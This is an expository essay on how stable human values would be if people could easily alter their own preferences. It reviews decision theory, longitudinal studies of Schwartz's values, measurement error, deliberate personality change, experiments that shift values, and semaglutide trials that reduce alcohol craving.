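# How stable human values are when people can alter their own preferences

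## What it means to change one's own preferences

People's preferences change over a lifetime, sometimes because they set out to change them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study these changes mostly as they happen today, slowly, with effort, and often without anyone choosing them. A less familiar question is what would happen to human values if people could easily change their own preferences.

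Someone who dislikes exercise but would like to enjoy it might run three mornings a week, find it dull for a couple of months, and by spring miss it on the days they skip. Someone else might take a hypothetical pill that stops them from caring about a particular friend. Both people end up with new preferences through a means they chose. But the runner's preferences change over months, and on any of those mornings they could stop, judging by preferences close to the ones they started with. The pill gives its user no such period in which to reconsider. Enjoying exercise also helps the runner get other things they already want, such as health or better sleep. The pill takes away something its user cared about for its own sake, and afterwards they have no motive to look for an antidote because they no longer feel they have lost anything.

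Self-alteration is a person's deliberate change of their own preferences, by whatever means. How fast a preference changes is a separate question from whether the new preference is bad. A pill that quickly made people enjoy exercise would trouble few people, while plenty of friendships fade over ten years without any drug. It is easy to argue against self-alteration by choosing an example in which the new preference is horrible and then blaming the speed of the change.

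### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to someone, and comparative because a person can only prefer jazz to something else. Many economists have used the word more narrowly, to summarise what a person chooses. On that definition, any lasting change in someone's choices is a change in their preferences, whatever happened in their mind. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view in *Preference Change* (2023), a short book on decision theory. They take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, and argue that talk of preferences could not explain behaviour if it only redescribed it. Changing one's own preferences hardly makes sense on the narrower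 definition, because someone who wants to enjoy running wants more than to choose running more often.

A value is a general, lasting standard by which a person judges many options, such as honesty or security. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), values hold across situations, and people rank them by importance and use them to judge actions, policies and other people. Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power and achievement, for example, are opposite benevolence and universalism. If people do rank their values, much value change is reordering, and someone can come to put benevolence above achievement while still valuing achievement. Schwartz also holds that people seldom notice their values' influence until two of them conflict, which suggests that a person about to alter a value may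 have a poor idea of how it has influenced them.

Whether a person's values have changed depends partly on how change is defined. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay defending the view that human values are malleable, distinguishes between replacing, developing and refining a value. Someone who gives up meat after changing their mind about the moral standing of animals has replaced a value. Someone who adds compassion to courage has developed one. Refinement is harder to classify. A woman who took honesty to mean not stating falsehoods might come to think that it also forbids misleading people with true statements. She would probably say that she values honesty exactly as she did before. Ammann counts this as a real change because the woman could have refined the value differently, for instance by deciding which white lies to allow. A researcher who asked her to rate the importance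 of honesty before and after might find no change in her ratings.

### Final preferences, and whether they change

Some preferences exist only to serve other preferences. In Ammann's example, a person who likes chocolates wants a yellow box close by because they believe there are chocolates in it, and they lose interest when they find it empty. Wanting the box is an instrumental preference. A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake, and wanting the chocolates is one, or at least closer to one.

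Strohmaier and Messerli call final preferences "fundamental", meaning that no other preference, combined with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies them. They argue that people must have some, because otherwise the chain of preferences would either go on forever, which a finite brain could not store, or loop. In a loop, a person might prefer philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefer thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance. Fundamental preferences vary from person to person. One believer wants to do good and obeys God because God commands the good, while another wants to obey God and does good for that reason. The two could behave alike for decades, but losing their faith would affect them quite differently.

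On this account, fundamental preference change happens when at least one of these bottom-level preferences changes, appears or disappears. Decision theory can distinguish this from learning a fact. In the standard model, a person values an act by its expected utility, which is found by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its utility (a number for how much the person wants it) and adding the results. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a person considering whether to apply to a university has a 0.4 chance of success, worth 20 once the effort is counted, and a 0.6 chance of wasted effort, worth −10. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 and not applying has 0, so the person applies. If they learn that the chance of success is only 0.3, applying comes to 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, and they don't apply. If the chance is still 0.4 but they no longer want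 to go to university, so that a place is worth −5, applying comes to 0.4 × (−5) − 0.6 × 10 = −8, and again they don't apply. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, but only the second involves a change of final preference (provided that the person didn't want the place for the sake of something else).

Information can still cause a fundamental change in preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The letter changed what the person wants without giving a reason for the change, since nothing in it showed that parties had become a worse means to anything. Whether a change is fundamental therefore depends on whether what the person learned justified it, given what they already wanted, and not on whether they learned something first.

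The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we need not suppose that people's final preferences change. In their account, a heroin addict has wanted euphoria throughout, and past use has only made it harder to produce. A follower of fashion who now dislikes shoulder pads has always wanted social distinction. If every case were like these, a pill could change what people know and how easily they can get what they want, but not their final preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences are located, so it would be surprising if it changed none of the final ones. They add, following the philosopher Richard Bradley, that the hidden goods and special assumptions needed to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Their reply is convincing for drugs and brain injury, but less so for ordinary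 life, where models with constant tastes and models with changing tastes often fit the same behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves think the fashion example is a fair warning against seeing new tastes everywhere.

People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and a lazy person may wish to like work. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wishes second-order desires and made them central to his account of what a person is. They are the usual motive for changing one's own preferences.

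### Changes that only look like changes of preference

People buy different food when they shop hungry than when they shop after dinner. If their old ranking returns when the hunger goes, their preferences have hardly changed in any sense that bears on their values. The line between a temporary state and a change in preferences is not sharp, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it as plausible to treat appetites that vary with blood sugar or hormones as "visceral preferences" in their own right, and a low mood that lasts three years is hard to tell from a change in what the person prefers.

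A change in the available options can also change what someone chooses without changing their preferences. In an example from the same entry, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange, because the guest prefers not to take the last piece of fruit. Coercion is the extreme case. Ammann classes what people do at gunpoint as forced behaviour, which leaves their values unchanged. But people who cannot have something sometimes stop wanting it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and it is a real change of preference, whatever one thinks of its cause.

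Delay creates a subtler illusion that preferences have changed. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. After 50 days they will want the single apple, as if they had changed their mind. But they may have weighed delay by the same rule all along, giving a one-day wait more weight the sooner it begins.

### Means of self-alteration

Several means of self-alteration exist already and one is imaginary. They run here from the least direct, where the person arranges conditions and hopes, to the most direct, where they would act on the preference itself:

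- Choosing one's surroundings. A person moves to a town where everybody cycles, or leaves a circle of heavy drinkers, and lets imitation and convenience do the rest.
- Habit, as with the runner: repeating an activity until the liking follows.
- Therapy, in which the person works with somebody else on the beliefs, associations and reactions that hold a preference in place.
- Drugs, which act on appetite, craving or anxiety through the body's chemistry, without needing an argument or a new experience.
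- Brain stimulation, with implanted electrodes or with magnetic fields or currents applied through the skull, which acts on a chosen region of the brain.
- Direct editing, which is hypothetical: picking out one preference, setting it as desired and touching nothing else.

More direct ways of changing one's preferences shorten the time between deciding to change and having changed, which leaves less time for second thoughts. They don't necessarily have larger effects. Emigrating, or having a child (a standard example of what philosophers call a transformative experience), may change a person more than any drug they will ever take.

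The philosopher Elijah Millgram has doubted whether a preference that someone deliberately gave himself would work as a preference. He imagines a car salesman who, to sell better, makes himself like the useless accessories his firm offers. The salesman loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted. He remembers how he came to like them, so he does not act on the liking. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire, because it lacked a genuine desire's connections to other commitments. For it to work as one, the salesman would also have to forget how he acquired it or form those connections. This seems too strong as a general rule. The runner remembers the dull months and still enjoys the run, perhaps because their reason for wanting to enjoy it still holds, whereas the salesman's reason ended when he lost his job. But the example does suggest that an editor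 who changed one preference without changing the person's related commitments might produce a preference that the person would disown.

Direct editing would also need more exact instructions than people are used to giving. Suppose someone ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C, in that order, and wants to like C better than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses such a case to show that more than one ranking can satisfy the request, including C, A, B and C, B, A. A natural remedy is to change as little as possible. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a rule of this kind from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which counts how many comparisons between pairs differ before and after. The rule excludes C, B, A, which reverses all three comparisons, but it can't choose between moving C to the top (C, A, B) and moving A to the bottom (B, C, A), because each reverses two. Hansson's fuller version therefore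 specifies which items are free to move. If the items were loyalty, honesty and ambition instead of mustards, the extra reversal could matter more to the person than the change they requested.

### Three senses of "stable"

To call human values stable may mean that they stay the same when a researcher measures them again years later. It may mean that people would keep them if they were free to choose others. Or it may mean that values would stay within some bounds over a long series of choices in which people repeatedly use their current values to choose their next ones.

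None of these implies the others. A man whose parents taught him to put obedience first might give the same answers at thirty and at sixty, yet wish the whole time that he cared about it less. Another person's priorities might shift every decade, even though they would refuse any pill that would change them. And a person who refuses every large change may accept a hundred small ones, each a slight improvement by their standards at the time, and end up with values they would have rejected at the start.

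Nearly all the evidence about human values comes from people for whom changing them was slow, difficult and uncertain. A value that lasts under those conditions may have lasted because its holder would have kept it anyway, or because it was too hard to change. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations through repeated surveys when change is about equally hard for everyone. Any conclusion about easy self-alteration is therefore an extrapolation. *The alignment stability problem*, an essay on goal change in AI systems, points out that people deliberately change their preferences without access to their own source code. But those who succeed today are a self-selected group who wanted the change enough to keep at it. If it took a minute, people would also do it out of boredom, to please a partner, or because of one bad evening. Easy changes might also be easy to reverse, as long as the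 altered person still wanted to reverse them, so it is not obvious whether the existing evidence overstates or understates how stable values would be.

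## How far values move in ordinary adult life

To find out whether values last, psychologists ask the same people to rate the same values again years later. The model most of them use is Schwartz's, whose ten values mostly fall into four groups:

- Openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge).
- Conservation: security, tradition, and conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or break social expectations).
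- Self-enhancement: achievement (success by social standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources).
- Self-transcendence: benevolence (care for the people around one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between stimulation and achievement. On Schwartz's circle, openness to change lies across from conservation, and self-enhancement across from self-transcendence. A person can think highly of values on opposite sides, such as freedom and obedience, because they aren't antonyms, but the two can conflict when the person has to act. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. Such situations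 keep coming up, so most people end up favouring one side of the circle. The circle is an idealisation, and only one of the 40 samples that Schwartz examined in 1992 matched it perfectly.

### What a questionnaire records

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate several dozen items, such as equality or an exciting life, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). A later questionnaire uses short portraits, which are easier for people who dislike abstract terms. One describes a woman who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and respondents rate how much each person is like them.

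Researchers then usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. A person who rates everything high and one who rates everything low can then get the same scores, which makes sense if choices depend on how values rank against each other. But someone who came to care less about everything by the same amount would seem not to have changed.

A group's average score on a value can change over time, and so can people's positions relative to one another. Suppose four colleagues rate security at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and ten years later they rate it at 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average has risen by one point, but everyone has kept their place in the order. Psychologists call this rank-order stability and measure it by the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which here is 1. If the later ratings had been 5, 4, 3 and 2, all four people would have changed and the correlation would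 have been −1, but the average would have stayed at 3.5. So neither measure alone shows how much people's values have changed.

Bardi and colleagues surveyed 811 secondary-school students in Germany and neighbouring countries at the start and end of a school year. The correlations between the two surveys ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 for the ten values, which researchers usually take as a sign of stability. But over those nine months, the students' average ratings of power and achievement rose, while those of benevolence and universalism fell.

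### What the panel studies found

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster et al., 2019) reviewed 19 publications on 25 adult samples whose members had answered questions about Schwartz's values at least twice. It found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Average scores changed little, and rarely in the way theory predicted. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and describes their value priorities as highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. Such adjectives are not much help, though, since *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) describes the same New Zealand results as moderate stability.

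Few studies have tracked adults' values for longer than three years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed young Italians for eight years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) analysed the 1,599 members of a Dutch panel who answered the values questions in all seven rounds between 2008 and 2020. The panel started from a random sample of households in the population register.

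| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 Italians aged 20 to 28 | 4 years, then 4 more | 0.69, then 0.77 (average) |
| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australians aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the value |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 (average) |
| Leijen and colleagues | the same people | 12 years | 0.44 (average) |

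The young Italians' values were the most stable, which is odd because psychologists expect values to settle with age. The Dutch results fit that expectation. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their own values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, who were in their teens and twenties when the study began and numbered only 106. A better questionnaire probably explains the high Italian figures more than steadier values do.

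Over the 12 years, the average Dutch ratings of security and universalism generally rose and those of stimulation fell, with the largest shifts among millennials. Average ratings of hedonism did not change within any generation, but younger generations rated it higher throughout. A researcher with only a survey from 2008 might therefore have concluded that people value pleasure less as they age, when the difference was between generations.

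*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses two longer German panels, one following peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years and the other following a sample of the general population for 26 years. In both, values kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement less so. These results are evidence against the older view that values are fixed by the mid-twenties.

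### How much of the change is measurement error

When people repeat a values questionnaire after four to six weeks, their answers differ somewhat, even though few people's values change that quickly. Bardi and colleagues report a correlation of around 0.90 after a month, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu report 0.75 after six weeks. People misread items, hesitate between a 5 and a 6, or answer in a bad mood. Such inconsistencies also lower correlations over ten years, where they can be mistaken for changes in values.

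With at least two intervals, it is possible to separate the two. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a post on a psychology blog, does this for a study that the psychologist Lowell Kelly began with engaged couples in the 1930s. The method assumes that a fixed share of stability survives each year, and that the questionnaire is equally unreliable every time. The observed correlation is then the questionnaire's reliability multiplied by the yearly stability once for each year that passes:

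observed correlation = reliability × (yearly stability)^years

In Kelly's study, the correlation for religious values was 0.75 after one year and 0.60 after twenty. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.80, which covers 19 years of change, so stability is 0.988 per year and 0.89 over ten years. Social values were the least stable, at 0.67 over ten years by the same calculation.

The method fits the Dutch panel surprisingly well. Rounds one year apart correlate at about 0.54, and the first and last rounds, 12 years apart, at 0.44. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.55 and a yearly stability of about 0.98, which predict a correlation of 0.52 for rounds three years apart. The actual figure was 0.525 both times. Without measurement error, the correlation over 12 years would be about 0.80. The observed 12-year correlation therefore falls short of 1 mostly because of whatever makes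 people answer inconsistently from one year to the next, and less because of lasting change.

That estimate may be too high for the population as a whole. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered every time, about a quarter of those who answered in 2008, and people who stay in a panel for 12 years may be steadier than those who leave. The calculation also treats temporary changes as error. Someone whose concern for security rises and falls with the news has unsteady values in a sense, even if their level of concern is the same a decade later.

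Smallenbroek and Stanciu avoided the first problem by including everyone aged 25 to 70 in the Dutch panel who had answered at least once, a total of 10,860 people. About half the variation in scores was between people, and half was within the same person over time. They describe the second half as change within individuals, but this somewhat overstates it. Differences in people's individual trends over time accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation, so most of the rest must be fluctuation or error. Average scores also changed slowly. Universalism changed fastest, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation over the 11 years.

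Results this small can depend on which value researchers assign each survey item to. Both Dutch teams used the same panel, whose members rate items from an older survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Leijen and colleagues treated "social recognition" as a measure of power and found no change in achievement. Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted it towards achievement and found a slight decline. They took their sorting from a joint analysis by members of both teams. The published version of that analysis, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025), concludes that the panel can measure eight of Schwartz's ten values, four of them with only one or two items each.

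### Values change in a pattern

Bardi and colleagues found that people who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly more about its neighbours on Schwartz's circle and less about the values opposite. To test whether values change independently, they calculated how far each person's rating of each value had moved and checked which movements went together. Besides the school students and the Australian adults, they studied two groups of first-year students at a British university, one over a year and the other over three months. The changes roughly followed the circle in all four groups.

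The pattern is loose. The circle's two main dimensions explained only about a third of the variation in people's changes, and in each study one or two values were out of place. In the three-month study, for example, people who came to rate stimulation higher tended to rate hedonism lower, although the two values are neighbours on the circle.

The pattern is unlikely to be a statistical artefact. The concern arises because subtracting each person's average makes the scores sum to zero, so a rise in one value forces a fall somewhere else. Bardi and colleagues argue that this doesn't determine where on the circle the fall will be. They also found the pattern among the Australians, who had chosen the most and least important values from short lists, so there was no average to subtract. Vecchione and colleagues later found it among the young Italians. Laboratory experiments that deliberately shift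 one value have produced a similar pattern.

Bardi and colleagues suggest that repeated conflict between values causes this pattern. If an employee has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, every objectionable request from the boss will bring the two values into conflict. One such episode may change nothing, but after many of them the person is likely to start caring less about one of the two. If this is right, it would be hard to change one value without changing others. Someone who took a drug to make them care more about independence might find, a year later, that they also cared less about tradition, which they hadn't intended. But in the four studies nobody was directing the changes in values, and in the laboratory experiments the researchers chose which value to shift. Neither kind of evidence shows whether people who made a lasting change to one of their own values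 would see related values change in the same way.

### Events that go with change

The Australian adults also completed a checklist of 33 life events. Each event had a score for how much it was likely to change a person's life, from 100 for the death of a spouse to 20 for a change of school. People with higher total scores had changed their values more over the two years, with a correlation of 0.25. This link was modest, accounting for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed, but it was stronger than the link with age. People with lower scores had steadier values, with correlations of up to 0.68 between the two surveys.

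The checklist was much worse at predicting which values would change. Only tradition shifted more among people with eventful years, and not in a consistent direction. Bardi and colleagues speculate that a severe shock makes some people more devout and leads others to give up their faith.

Other researchers have found value changes after migration, the birth of a child, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Ordinary roles, such as partner or parent, may matter as much as shocks. In the Dutch panel, Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that younger adults came to care more about benevolence and conformity and less about stimulation and achievement, at about the age when Dutch people settle with a partner and start families. Presumably very few of them had children in order to change their values.

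### How much change people expect

People who could alter their own values would have to guess what they will care about later, and there is some evidence that people guess badly. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a television show's website. In the values part of the study, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's model. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

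Quoidbach and colleagues compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For instance, they compared what 30-year-olds predicted for the next decade with what 40-year-olds recalled about the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The difference was largest among the young but persisted among people over 50. They conclude that people believe they have now become who they will always be, a belief they call the end of history illusion.

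The older group may have remembered more change than there was. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the study relied on memory where it needed data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had such data, but only for personality. They compared their own results with those of a national survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On their index of agreement, where a higher number means less change, actual change came to 0.52, remembered change to 0.51 and predicted change to 0.65, so people seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change.

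Measurement error makes this reply weaker than it looks. The Americans answered twice, a decade apart, with new errors each time, so the 0.52 includes a good deal of error as well as change. The participants who remembered or predicted gave both of their answers in one sitting, where a misunderstood item would tend to affect both answers in the same way. If remembered change looks as large as the measured change, which includes more error, people are probably exaggerating how much they have changed. Replication Index puts the error-corrected stability of personality over ten years at about 0.82. The two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable, but the predictions may have been no worse than the memories.

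*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, measuring their values and personality. Participants predicted slightly less change than they later remembered, as the end-of-history illusion implies. But both predictions and memories fell well short of the measured change, whereas memories should have exceeded it if people exaggerate how much they have changed. Measurement error inflates measured change, so the study doesn't settle how accurate the predictions or memories were.

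Molouki and colleagues found that their participants expected to change mostly for the better. In a separate survey, people said of nearly every value that they would be displeased to care less about it. Yet about half the students in the year-long study ended up with lower ratings overall, and few had expected this.

The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is stronger for everyday preferences, where memory is less likely to mislead them. Few people forget, for example, that they used to have a different best friend. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 7,130 people about preferences such as their favourite food, favourite music and best friend, and people remembered more changes over the past decade than they predicted for the next. In a smaller study, participants said they would pay more for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band than for a concert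 next week by their favourite band from ten years ago. Someone who assumes their tastes will last may overpay for a ticket, but they could lose much more by using a permanent edit to lock those tastes in.

### What holds values in place

Much of the stability of an adult's values may come from their surroundings. Comparisons of different groups of people before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that security became more important and then returned to its earlier level as the danger receded. People also choose surroundings that suit their values. Someone who already values order and joins the police, for example, will find few reasons there to stop valuing it. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees that found signs of such self-selection.

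If people could easily alter their own values, some of these influences would remain. A man who made himself care less about conformity would still have the same boss, neighbours and parents, and they might gradually talk him back into it. The difficulty of changing would disappear, but no panel study can estimate how much of the measured stability is due to that difficulty. The standard questionnaires also have no item on whether respondents are content with the values they report.

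## What deliberate change can achieve today

Researchers have tested several ways of changing people on purpose, from the least direct, exercises repeated for weeks, to the most direct, an electric current in the brain. Some tests measured appetites (felt pulls towards something, such as a craving for a drink), some measured personality traits (how a person usually thinks, feels and behaves), and some measured values. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) uses a scheme from personality psychology that places traits in one layer and goals and values in another. For example, someone can become tidier without coming to think that tidiness is important, and someone who has thought it important for decades can still be untidy.

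### Training a trait

Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset. In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) ran two 16-week randomized experiments to test whether people can change these traits because they want to. In both, participants who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it, and more of the matching behaviour, over the following weeks.

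In the first experiment, some participants also set themselves new goals every week, but they did no better than a control group. According to Good Medicine (2015), a clinician's blog, Hudson and Fraley wondered whether the goals had been too vague. In the second experiment, they coached some students to plan specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend and suggesting lunch, and to write rules of the form "if this happens, I will do that". These students changed more than those who weren't coached.

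The students in the second experiment also completed a daily checklist of what they had done. The British Psychological Society finds this more convincing than personality ratings, because people can remember whether they hugged someone today more easily than how talkative they have been. But the checklists are still self-reports, and a student who has spent weeks planning to be warmer may remember hugs better.

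*A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) combined 26 results from seven studies of programmes for deliberate personality change. According to its supplement, the average change from before a programme to after it was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.43, so the true average could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Extraversion (0.38) and conscientiousness (0.31) clearly increased. For the other three traits, the intervals include zero.

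Haehner and colleagues also estimated how much people change without a programme. Over three months, people aged about 21 change by around 0.04 standard deviations, and those who want to change a trait but get no help change by about 0.14. If these figures are comparable, the programmes add only about 0.08 to the change seen in people who want to change but get no help, and the confidence interval is wide enough that the programmes may add nothing. Randomized comparisons, such as Hudson and Fraley's second experiment, are better evidence that exercises help.

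The changes don't seem to fade quickly. Where researchers measured people again some time after the programme, the average change since the start was 0.37. This doesn't show that people kept improving by themselves, because only some studies had a follow-up, and those studies had already found a larger-than-average change (0.31) when the programme ended. Most participants in this research are young, with an average age of about 26. Age may not matter much, however, since Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) found that a personality intervention affected emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults.

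People may be able to change some traits without wanting to. In a later trial, Hudson asked more than 400 students to choose a trait, then secretly gave half of them challenges for a different one. According to SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, students who completed more of the conscientiousness challenges became more conscientious, even if they didn't know why they had received them. Completing many challenges itself takes some conscientiousness, so the cause may partly run the other way. Challenges for emotional stability had no effect on students who hadn't chosen that trait, or made them less emotionally stable.

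Psychotherapy also changes traits, mostly as a side effect of treating something else. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention*, a 2017 meta-analysis, combined 207 studies of treatments that lasted 24 weeks on average. According to the summary in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, neuroticism fell most, extraversion rose somewhat, and most of the change came in the first few weeks. The meta-analysis itself found that the type of therapy made little difference. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, and those in treatment for substance use changed least.

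Some of these changes in traits are probably changes in preference too. Becoming more extraverted partly means coming to enjoy company, and a person may enjoy company for its own sake. But a student who now phones friends every week might enjoy the calls or might only find them easier, and a score for extraversion doesn't distinguish the two. The score also doesn't show whether the student has come to think friendship more important. Many people who take up such exercises presumably value friendship already and want to act accordingly.

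### Tasks that shift values

Other experiments have tried to change values themselves. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 articles describing 25 experiments that tried to change how important people consider Schwartz's values. The samples ranged from 4 to 276 people, and most participants were undergraduates and women. More than half of the experiments targeted only self-transcendence, the group of values concerned with other people's welfare.

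In a British experiment, the psychologist Gregory Maio and colleagues had 175 students rank their values, then showed them a made-up ranking, presented as their peers' average, that put one group of values at the top. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a short essay about the top-ranked values, and wrote about why their peers might admire them. Afterwards they rated those values as more important and the opposite ones as less important. This method would be hard to use on oneself because it depends on believing that the made-up ranking is real.

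A half-hour exercise by Sharon Arieli and colleagues in Israel would be easier to adapt. Students read evidence that people are kinder than is often thought, and went through a checklist of helpful things that most people do. They then described a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. A control group did similar tasks about personality. The exercise raised the importance students placed on self-transcendence by 0.53 standard deviations, and in a second experiment it made them more likely to help others. In a third, with 58 students, the increase was still 0.43 standard deviations after four weeks.

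Only one other experiment among the 25 followed up with people that long after the task. It was a Japanese study of 140 women students, with a follow-up at three months. Most of the rest measured values on the same day or within a couple of weeks. Some experiments barely involved a task. German teenagers watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* and afterwards rated universalism higher and conservation lower. In China, researchers measured the values of four people before and after a 180-day simulation of life in space.

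The size of the shifts is a reason for caution. In the Dutch panel, the value that moved fastest changed by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, a change of 0.43 would take more than 20 years, yet the Israeli students seem to have changed that much in half an hour. Perhaps adults' values move slowly only because so little in ordinary life pushes them steadily in one direction. But part of the shift may be temporary. Russo and colleagues point out that a cue can bring a value to mind and lead people to rate it higher straight afterwards. They expect lasting change to require repetition and some conscious reconsideration. A cue is a less convincing explanation for shifts measured four weeks later, though a student who once wrote an essay in praise of benevolence might still want to appear consistent when the same researchers ask again.

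Russo and colleagues call these changes voluntary, which seems too generous because the researchers chose which value to change and usually explained their purpose only at the end. The experiments are therefore better evidence that persuasion can change how people rate their values than that people can deliberately change a value themselves. Someone who wanted to change might do better because they could repeat the exercise every week, or worse because they would know its purpose.

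### Drugs that weaken a craving

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals, and doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity. It became a candidate treatment for alcohol use disorder (trouble stopping or controlling one's drinking) after some patients noticed that they had lost interest in alcohol. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on rodents that suggest how it works. In rodents, the drug reaches the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, and reduces the rise in dopamine that alcohol normally causes there. If the same happens in people, the drug would make alcohol less rewarding.

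Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people weekly injections of a low dose of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None of them was seeking treatment or trying to drink less. The researchers recorded their drinking at home and also offered them their favourite drink in a laboratory, before treatment and again after about eight weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in the second session, although only 25 people provided complete data for this comparison.

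Two trials from 2026 studied people who did want help. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder and comorbid obesity* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 108 people treated in Copenhagen for 26 weeks, with the weekly dose raised in steps to 2.4 mg for those who could tolerate it. Everyone was also offered cognitive behavioural therapy. Hendershot and colleagues had used lower doses, starting at 0.25 mg, doubling that after four weeks, and going no higher than 1 mg in the last week. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (AJMC, 2026) describes a Colorado trial in which Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 people semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks.

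| Outcome, compared with placebo | Hendershot and colleagues | Klausen and colleagues | Colorado trial (AJMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday craving | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Heavy drinking days | Fell faster | Fewer | Fewer |
| Drinks on days when people drank | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Total drinking, averaged over all days | No clear difference | Lower | No clear difference |

The Copenhagen patients began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, those on semaglutide had about 5 and those on placebo about 9. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale in the semaglutide group and by 6.1 in the placebo group, so people who received only saline and therapy improved about two thirds as much. Some of the placebo group's reported progress may not have been real, because their average blood level of a substance that forms when people drink did not fall, while the semaglutide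 group's did. They may instead have cut down before the first blood test, since people often start drinking less once they contact a trial.

The drug seems to affect how much people drink once they start more than whether they drink at all. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) compares it to a brake on heavy drinking. Hendershot and colleagues found no difference in the number of days on which people drank, and in Copenhagen the difference in alcohol-free days fell just short of statistical significance. The Colorado trial also missed its main target, which was to reduce people's craving when researchers presented alcohol cues in a laboratory.

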